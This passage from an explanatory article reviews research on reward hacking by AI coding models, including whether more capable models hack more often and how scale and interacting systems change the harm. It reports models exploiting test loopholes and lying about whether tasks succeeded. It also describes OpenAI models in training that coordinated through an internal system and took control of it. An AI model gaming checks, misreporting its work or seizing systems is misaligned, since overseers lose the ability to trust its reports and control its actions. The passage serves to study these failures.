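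The last two studies report conflicting results for almost the same model. Their tasks and the available exploits differ, so *Coding or Cheating?* is too small a test to support a general claim that Anthropic has solved the problem. It also found that more models tended to attempt hacks on tasks at the limit of what models could solve. Greater capability may therefore both increase and reduce hacking, since a stronger model can find more hacks but needs them less often on a given task.

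Rogero's survey of whether more capable models hack more often found mixed results. Cursor's audit found that they generally hacked more often, except among GPT models, and another benchmark found the same except among Claude models. A third found that more capable models hacked less. There is stronger evidence that hacks have become more sophisticated. Early systems stumbled on simple loopholes, whereas recent ones carry out long sequences of steps and often explain in their written reasoning what they are doing.

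### More users and more interacting systems

None of these experiments varies the number of a product's users. When a fault affects each user separately, the number of cases grows in proportion to use. Rogero cites a study of real programming sessions by Transluce, a research nonprofit, which judged that nearly 2% contained severe misbehaviour, such as lying about whether a task had succeeded. At that rate, almost 20,000 of every million sessions would contain severe misbehaviour. If a better model halved the rate while use grew fourfold, the number of cases would still double.

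The effects of interaction are less predictable. Alibaba's advertising bidders gained less when 1,000 of them ran at once, and Facebook's ranking changed what political parties wrote only because it reached most of their audience. Neither effect would appear in small experiments on single users or bidders. But adding learners can also reduce harm. In Calvano's simulated markets, high prices were harder to sustain with more sellers.

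Rogero describes how OpenAI's models, while in training, spent more than two months passing messages and coordinating through an internal software system, and later gained control of it. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. Nobody ran the same training with isolated agents, so it is unclear whether coordination made the hacking worse or whether a single agent would have found the same weaknesses more slowly.
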